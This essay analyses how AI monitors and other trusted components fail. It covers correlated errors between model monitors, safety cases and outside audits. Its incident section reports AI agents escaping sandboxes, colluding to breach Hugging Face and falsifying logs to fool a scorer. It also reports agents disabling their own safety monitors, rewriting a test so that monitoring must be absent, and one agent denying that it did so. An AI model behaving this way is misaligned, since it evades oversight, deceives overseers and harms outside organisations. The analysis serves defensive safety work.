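But the tests cover only the kinds of bad action that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring trajectories, the full sequences of steps a model takes. It found that models with better results on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use. That is a good reason to build tests from incidents, but such tests can be built only after an incident has happened and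 somebody has noticed it.

A third argument is that an older, weaker model may be easier to trust as a monitor. A monitor can let a bad action through because it doesn't recognise that the action is bad, or because it does and approves it anyway. Audits can't yet rule out deliberate approval. But a model too weak to plan a convincing deception is less likely to attempt one, and an older model has a longer record of use. A developer might therefore use last year's model to monitor this year's.

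A weaker monitor may miss what a stronger model does. If an agent uses a method of attack unfamiliar to the monitor, its commands may look harmless. The developer can partly compensate by giving the monitor extra information, such as a complete record of the agent's commands and its written reasoning. This helps only as long as the reasoning is informative.

### What a second monitor adds

A designer who doubts one monitor can add another and stop any action that either flags. Suppose each monitor misses 5% of bad actions. If their misses are independent, both miss a given bad action with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

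Let *p* be each monitor's miss rate and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Then

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 0.02625, or about 2.6%, which is more than ten times the 0.25% for independent monitors.

| Correlation between misses | Bad actions that both miss, per 10,000 | Chance that the second monitor misses what the first missed |
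|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 73 | 14.5% |
| 0.25 | 144 | 28.8% |
| 0.5 | 263 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 500 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor only about halves the number of misses. A much less accurate monitor could do as well if its misses were independent of the first one's. If it missed half of all bad actions, for example, the two together would miss 2.5%. A designer choosing a second monitor should therefore consider how it differs from the first as well as how accurate it is.

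The second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, one monitor raises about 100,000 false alarms over a billion actions, and two raise up to 200,000.

Designers can estimate the correlation by running both monitors on the same planted bad actions and counting the ones that both miss. With 200 planted actions and a 5% miss rate for each monitor, we would expect about five joint misses if the correlation is 0.5, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.5%. A joint miss rate of a few per cent is easy to measure, unlike the tiny failure rates that aircraft software requires. The result holds only for bad actions that resemble the planted ones.

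### How often models make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson found that students who wrote programs separately made many of the same mistakes. Language models have even more in common than those students did, since developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

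| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Nearly every pair agreed more often than expected by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Both effects are small compared with the gap between 42% and 13%, so choosing a monitor from a different company removes only part of the overlap. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

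Goel and colleagues used a measure that corrects for how often two accurate models would agree anyway:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would give the same answer about 81.3% of the time. If they instead agree on 90% of the questions, κ is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers.

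Goel and colleagues then tested whether models used as judges favour models like themselves. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Models more similar to a judge also tended to be more accurate, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

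In one case, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when they used the best model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. Such a judge approves wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. A weak monitor watching a strong agent would probably raise false alarms about sound work and approve mistakes they share.

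Both studies found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The overlap in their mistakes rose with accuracy. They caution that they have shown only a correlation, but the trend is evidence against the hope that better monitors will also be more independent.

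None of these figures can simply replace ρ in the calculation above. The leaderboard figures measure whether two models choose the same wrong answer, whereas ρ measures whether they fail on the same items. Kim and colleagues' remaining test comes closer to measuring ρ. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65 for typical models from different companies. But any quirk in the human ratings counts as an error by both models, which raises the correlation.

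The models in these studies are also much weaker than today's, and answering exam questions is very different from reviewing an agent's commands. The findings are still a good reason not to assume that models' errors are independent, and Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of model and judge against answers known to be correct. However, the findings concern unintended errors. If two models share a hidden preference, as models trained from the same starting weights can, both might approve the same bad action because of it, and ordinary test questions would not reveal the preference.

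### Anthropic's use of Claude to rate Claude

Anthropic relies on its own models for measurement as well as for work. In September 2026 it published an index of how far AI has taken over its research and development. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the company built it:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail.
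2. Claude studied how each kind of task was done and how much AI contributed.
3. Separate Claude models graded the results on a six-step scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

According to the index, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported no measured area in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

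Using a separate copy of Claude as the grader gives little protection against shared errors. If Claude tends to overrate AI's part in a task, it can do so both when it studies the task and when it grades it. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. People could check much of this with little effort. If every task counted equally, grading a random 400 by hand would estimate the 26% to within about 4 percentage points.

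In a study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic compared a model's judgements with a separate record. The model read each session and classified the kind of work, and the researchers then checked automatic logs of whether any lines of code had changed. Code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. The logs come from conventional software, so they don't share the model's errors, but researchers can't use them to check subtler labels, such as who made the decisions in a session.

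The monitoring figures from the September post have a different gap because they don't show how many bad actions the monitor missed. One block per 47,000 decisions, over a billion decisions, is about 21,000 blocks. If every block was justified, that figure would be the same whether the monitor caught 95% of bad actions and missed about 1,100, or caught half and missed about 21,000.

A monitor also can't catch actions that are never sent to it. According to the blogger thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. This violated James Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every access, and a more accurate AI monitor would not have helped.

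### OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model. OpenAI describes alignment, meaning the model's tendency to behave as intended, as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

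The overview reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its programming agent, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. The overview also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

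These two findings make the number of flags harder to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and a monitor flags 90 of them. If Astra also misbehaves in 100 tasks but the monitor flags only 45, the number of flags halves even though Astra misbehaves just as often. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to know what share of Astra's misbehaviour its reviewers catch.

OpenAI has some evidence for the more favourable reading, that Astra is better behaved. Astra evaded the monitors mainly when testers told it to, and it did better than Sol in other alignment tests. OpenAI also saw no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning. Astra may well be better behaved, but the evidence is weaker than a halving of flags suggests. The monitor and the alignment tests aren't independent, because a model that conceals its intentions would get past the monitor and also look better aligned in any test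 that relies on what it writes.

Giving layers different evidence can make them more independent. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the system combines classifiers that read a model's internal activity with automated investigators that work in several stages. Such a classifier might catch an action that looks innocent in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI would still have to measure how often the classifiers and investigators both miss the same action.

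eWeek also reports what happens after an alert. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it was false, the flagged process stops. This is a sensible default, because an overworked reviewer then causes a delay and not a breach. It does nothing for bad actions that raise no alert.

### Safety cases

Developers who rely on a monitor can set out their reasons for doing so in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (which includes training) or deploy. It adds that safety cases can inform decisions about using a model inside the company.

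The form is useful here because it separates claims that are easy to run together. A safety case for a company whose agents work under AI monitors might include these:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Every action passes through a monitor | System logs and settings | Access to the company's systems |
| The monitor catches most known kinds of bad action | Results on planted cases | The monitor, and freedom to plant new cases |
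| A second monitor catches most of what the first misses | Number of cases that both miss | Both monitors' results on the same cases |
| Staff act on alerts in time | Records of alerts and responses | The records, and interviews with staff |
| The agent isn't hiding its bad actions | Audits, and the agent's written reasoning | The agent, its reasoning and perhaps its weights |

Conventional software can establish most of the first claim, and ordinary testing supports the second and third. The last is the hardest to support, since the agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. A safety case shows which conclusion depends on the missing evidence, but doesn't supply that evidence.

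### What outside evaluators can check

Readers have to take the developer's word for most of the figures in these documents. They can't repeat OpenAI's simulation of internal tasks or count the actions that Anthropic's monitor blocked. Even honest developers can publish wrong figures. On 22 September OpenAI (2026) corrected some of Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because it had configured the test wrongly. Outsiders with only the published scores would have had little chance of finding the error.

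METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has done much of the outside checking. It accepts no payment for this work, but its *Featured Research* discloses that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. According to METR, the companies could decide which non-public evidence it published but had no control over its conclusions. METR also reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

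Outside reviewers can also find that a developer's argument doesn't support its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and poorly framed to provide much evidence. METR also objected that AI could speed up research considerably, and so add to the risk, well before automating it completely. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes those changes into account.

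A later investigation by METR had much better access but could show readers less of the evidence. Over about 11 weeks to late October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's work. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure on one index of test scores was 1.9, compared with 1.7 in Anthropic's published account of a recent model. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. METR also compared public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown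 calls, research group says*.

An outsider without access to unreleased models could not have made that correction. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers therefore still have to take someone's word, though relying on METR's is an improvement on relying on Anthropic's because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer.

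A separate arrangement from October gives outsiders more continuous access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe in general terms what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removals. Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need permission to publish.

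With this access, METR could check several claims in the table above, including whether every agent's actions pass through a monitor, but it may not have enough people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed the step but said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI laboratory. Large banks, Anthropic's own comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people can't read 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, so they would have to sample them or use a model of their own, preferably one whose mistakes differ from Claude's.

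## Where the positions disagree and what failures show

The approaches to trusted components part ways on four questions:

- Can a designer specify what an exempt component is supposed to do?
- Do failures arise inside the verified part of a system or in the assumptions around it?
- Do separate checks fail separately?
- Is a component that may pursue its own ends the same problem as a component with bugs?

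Five failures between 2024 and 2026 provide some evidence on each.

### Five failures

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs partly inside the Windows kernel, where a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent customers a small data file meant to help Falcon recognise attacks. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the file relied on 21 input values but Falcon supplied only 20. A checking program had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 inputs. Earlier files of the same kind had worked because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to read it. CrowdStrike added a check on the number of inputs, began releasing such files in stages, and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

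A contributor calling themselves Jia Tan planted a backdoor in two early 2024 releases of xz Utils, a free set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. It could let an intruder in through a computer's remote-login service. Jia Tan had by then done more than two years of useful work on the project and become a co-maintainer. Anyone could read the project's public source code, but part of the backdoor was only in the release archives, which Linux distributions assumed matched that code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while investigating why logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. Most stable distributions had not yet adopted the bad releases. The others went back to older versions, and the original maintainer removed the backdoor.

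In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes (isolated environments) and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could reach an internal store of software packages that could itself reach the internet. Agents used the store to exchange messages and then to get out of the sandboxes. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledges in its August technical report that blocking direct access was not enough when a shared service offered an indirect route.

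Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the package store. The responders repaired it, the tests resumed two days later, and agents were back on the internet the day after that. OpenAI has since put two separate layers of network control around risky work and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation.

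OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, believed the models had no internet access, as the prompts stated, but had not checked every route to the internet before starting. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs, and promised to monitor test transcripts more closely and carry out more checks on its vendors.

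The most recent failures involved the monitors themselves. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two episodes, on 3 and 6 October. In the first, a researcher had told an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol not to post anything in Slack, the workplace chat app. The agent eventually decided that this ruled out safety alerts too, and had them suppressed. In the second, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed the monitor from software it was copying, then denied doing so when the user asked.

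Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, adds that the Astra agent replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required monitoring to be absent. OpenAI had been relying on agents to keep monitoring switched on in whatever they launched. It has since specifically instructed the AI reviewer that checks its coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to automatically shut down any that fall short.

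### Why the cases give no failure rate

We know about these cases because something failed and somebody noticed, so they don't show how often similar components work. CrowdStrike had sent out many files without a comparable crash, and nobody knows how many backdoors like the one in xz Utils remain undiscovered.

The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the first two disclosures, which came within nine days, did not establish an industry pattern. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta have since acknowledged incidents too. OpenAI kept searching its records, and by 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. The later reports make an isolated accident unlikely, but some of the increase must come from the searching.

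Anthropic's review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs had an open route to the internet, and four of the six were attempts at the same exercise. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute. That is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. Neither figure estimates how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

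### Whether anyone can specify the task

Goguen and Meseguer believed that a designer could state exactly how each privileged program may interact with the rest of the system. Williams asked only for constraints that rule out abuse. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI also hope to write specifications for AI systems. Landwehr was more doubtful, because the security model of his day gave designers little help in judging trusted programs.

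Christodorescu and colleagues explain why permissions are harder to set for AI agents. A phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can write its permissions once. An agent's permissions have to be worked out from the user's request alone. If the user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, the agent should be able to open that issue's page and write in the comment box, and do nothing else in GitLab. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions.

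The system could wipe the agent's memory and work out new permissions from the new request, which is safe but throws away what the agent has learned. Otherwise it has to work out the permissions while the agent's memory contains text that an attacker may have written. The issue might also depend on another one that the user never mentioned, and a good summary would then cover both. Christodorescu and colleagues call for policy languages precise enough for software to reason about how each new request changes what the agent may do.

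The CrowdStrike failure supports the case for specifications. "The program must supply as many values as the file uses" is an exact requirement, and a short piece of conventional code can enforce it.

The AI cases look worse for them because the agents were working from instructions in ordinary language. Anthropic's prompt didn't limit where a model could look for the secret it had to find, and Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. OpenAI's Sol agent stretched a rule about Slack messages to cover safety alerts. The Astra agent knew it must never disable the monitor, but when it delegated the work to a second agent, it said to keep monitoring "as appropriate". Both agents then took this as permission to remove the monitor.

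Yet "monitoring stays on" is as exact as CrowdStrike's missing requirement, and conventional software outside the agents' control could have enforced it. The supporters therefore have the better argument about particular limits on an agent's task, although the doubters have the better one about the task as a whole. It is still unclear how much harm limits alone can prevent.

Researchers could measure this by giving several teams the same few hundred agent tasks and having each team write permissions independently. The users who set the tasks would label a list of actions, hidden from the teams, as acceptable or harmful. If most teams' permissions blocked nearly all the harmful actions and few of the acceptable ones, specification would be practical. If competent teams wrote conflicting permissions for the same task, a proof that the agent obeyed one of them would provide little assurance.

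### Whether failures arise in the verified part or in its assumptions

Heiser and the seL4 Foundation argue for proving the most critical part and listing what the proof assumes. seL4's record supports them, since its known bugs lay outside the proofs. Bellovin objects that people often can't say what they depend on. In *What Must We Trust?* he recalls that his group's workstations took critical files from a file server, yet nobody counted the server as part of the trusted computing base.

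The backdoor in xz Utils is a clear example of this. The standard remote-login program did not use xz Utils, but some distributions had modified that program to work with another component, which loaded the compression code. The security of remote login therefore came to depend partly on a compression tool. Similarly, OpenAI had installed its package store partly to reduce direct contact with the outside world, but the store became the agents' main way out.

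All five failures involved an assumption that people had not tested adequately. But none of the accounts describes a formal proof of the part that failed, so the cases can't show how often failures occur despite a proof. The OpenAI breach offers some support for verification. Before one agent reached the internet, it gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. A verified kernel might have prevented that step, though not the escape through the package store.

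OpenAI also points out that a true assumption can become false. Several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a gap that none would have opened alone. OpenAI recommends that companies use AI agents to attack their own systems continuously, to check that their security guarantees still hold. A list of assumptions like seL4's would need the same continuous testing, because an audit done in January is weak evidence about the system in June.

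Researchers could settle the question by following comparable verified and unverified systems for several years. The operators would list their assumptions at the start, and an outside panel would attribute each security failure to a broken guarantee, a false assumption on the list, or a false assumption that nobody had listed. A large number of failures of the third kind would support Bellovin. But if the verified systems failed far less often than the unverified ones, the proofs would have been worthwhile even if every remaining failure came from a false assumption.

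### Whether separate checks fail separately

OpenAI concludes from the breach that companies need several overlapping and independent controls, so that a group of agents has to defeat all of them at once. Wheeler's use of a second compiler also depends on independence. But Knight and Leveson showed that separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs, and studies of language models have found that different models make some of the same errors.

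Several of the failures had a common cause, even though the checks involved looked separate. CrowdStrike's checking program relied on the same false assumption as the file it was checking. Many OpenAI workloads used the same credentials for the package store. Meta's incident and Anthropic's three may not be independent evidence about two companies, because Tom's Guide reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which was also Anthropic's partner.

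OpenAI's agents were meant to be isolated from one another. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during one period of the attack quickly joined in. If the isolation had worked, one agent's discovery would have helped only that agent.

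OpenAI's agents tended to go wrong on the same hard tasks, much as Knight and Leveson had suspected that programmers go wrong on the same hard parts of a problem. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the agents' persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of the breach.

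An independent check exposed the xz Utils backdoor. Freund found it because he noticed a delay, not by reviewing the source code or comparing archives, so the attacker who had fooled everyone doing those things did not fool him. But he wasn't looking for a backdoor and might have missed a slightly faster one.

OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found in early experiments that its AI reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its search for such behaviour, so replaying the same incident is an easy test. The October cases were a harder test. According to Zorz, OpenAI already required the reviewer for all internal use of its coding agents and expected it to block attempts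 to get around security measures, but nothing automatically stopped either run.

A red team (people or agents that attack a system to test it) could directly measure whether controls fail independently. It would attack each control alone, then again after defeating the control before it. Suppose a network control stops 95% of attempts when tested alone, but only 60% of attempts by agents that have already escaped the sandbox. The designer should rely on the 60% figure. The red team would need new attacks for each test.

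### Whether a component with its own ends is a different problem

The military designers of the 1970s worried more about planted code than about honest mistakes, and the government vetted people before giving them access to secrets. The xz Utils backdoor is the kind of attack those designers feared. The person who planted it had no clearance and was known only by a name and a long record of good work. They gained the power to publish releases because of that record.

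An AI model has no author in this sense, because employees don't write its behaviour line by line. A company still has good reason to vet its staff, since a dishonest employee could plant a backdoor that inspection might never find. But OpenAI found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had become more common during training runs that contributed to the main model behind the breach. In some cases the model had earned a reward for it. Nobody had intended this, so a background check on every employee would not have revealed it.

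On one view, this makes little difference to security. Rushby's case for containing a hostile component does not depend on how it became hostile. A manager at the security company Forescout makes the related point in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that security teams have long dealt with overlooked network connections and excessive permissions, which AI agents find faster and in greater numbers. Anthropic likewise considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which treated their environment as a simulation.

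The opposing view is that an AI agent, unlike a bug, may look for a way out, as OpenAI's agents did. Those that reasoned for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the automatic scorer. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

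OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different runs or different records, but outsiders can't check. The disagreement matters because a record of good behaviour is much weaker evidence if the component can edit it.

Anthropic's incidents also show that a model's behaviour matters after the isolation has failed. All three models had the same false information, but they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

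- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and kept attacking.
- Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, because the models faced different exercises. Still, if the infrastructure were the only problem, these differences would not have mattered, and one organisation would have suffered further intrusion.

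Vetting a model differs from vetting a person in two other ways. A background check covers one person, but a company may run thousands of copies of a model, all with the same tendencies. On the other hand, testers can put a model in the same situation a thousand times and count how often it behaves a certain way, which no investigator can do with an applicant for a security clearance.

The old approach therefore carries over well to containment, where the designer assumes the worst about a component and limits what it can do. But it is a poor fit when the designer needs the component's judgement, as with a model that monitors other models or approves documents for release. For such judgements, the military relied on investigation and the threat of prosecution, and neither has a close equivalent for a model.

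OpenAI doesn't yet know why its agents disabled their monitoring in October. They may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have a particular tendency to evade it. To find out, OpenAI plans to run paired tests, restart the agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine the models' internal activity.

A useful test would give agents two versions of the same job, one obstructed by a safety monitor and the other by an equally inconvenient ordinary program. Suppose that in 1,000 runs of each version, agents removed the monitor 40 times and the ordinary program 20 times. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 100, so the result would suggest a tendency to evade monitoring. Similar rates would suggest carelessness. The tests would also have to look like real work.

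The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to go further and establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one is never rewarded for cheating, and then giving both the same impossible tasks. If only the copy rewarded for cheating tried to break out, developers could treat the behaviour much like a bug, with a cause they can find and remove. If both copies tried, correcting the rewards would not be enough.
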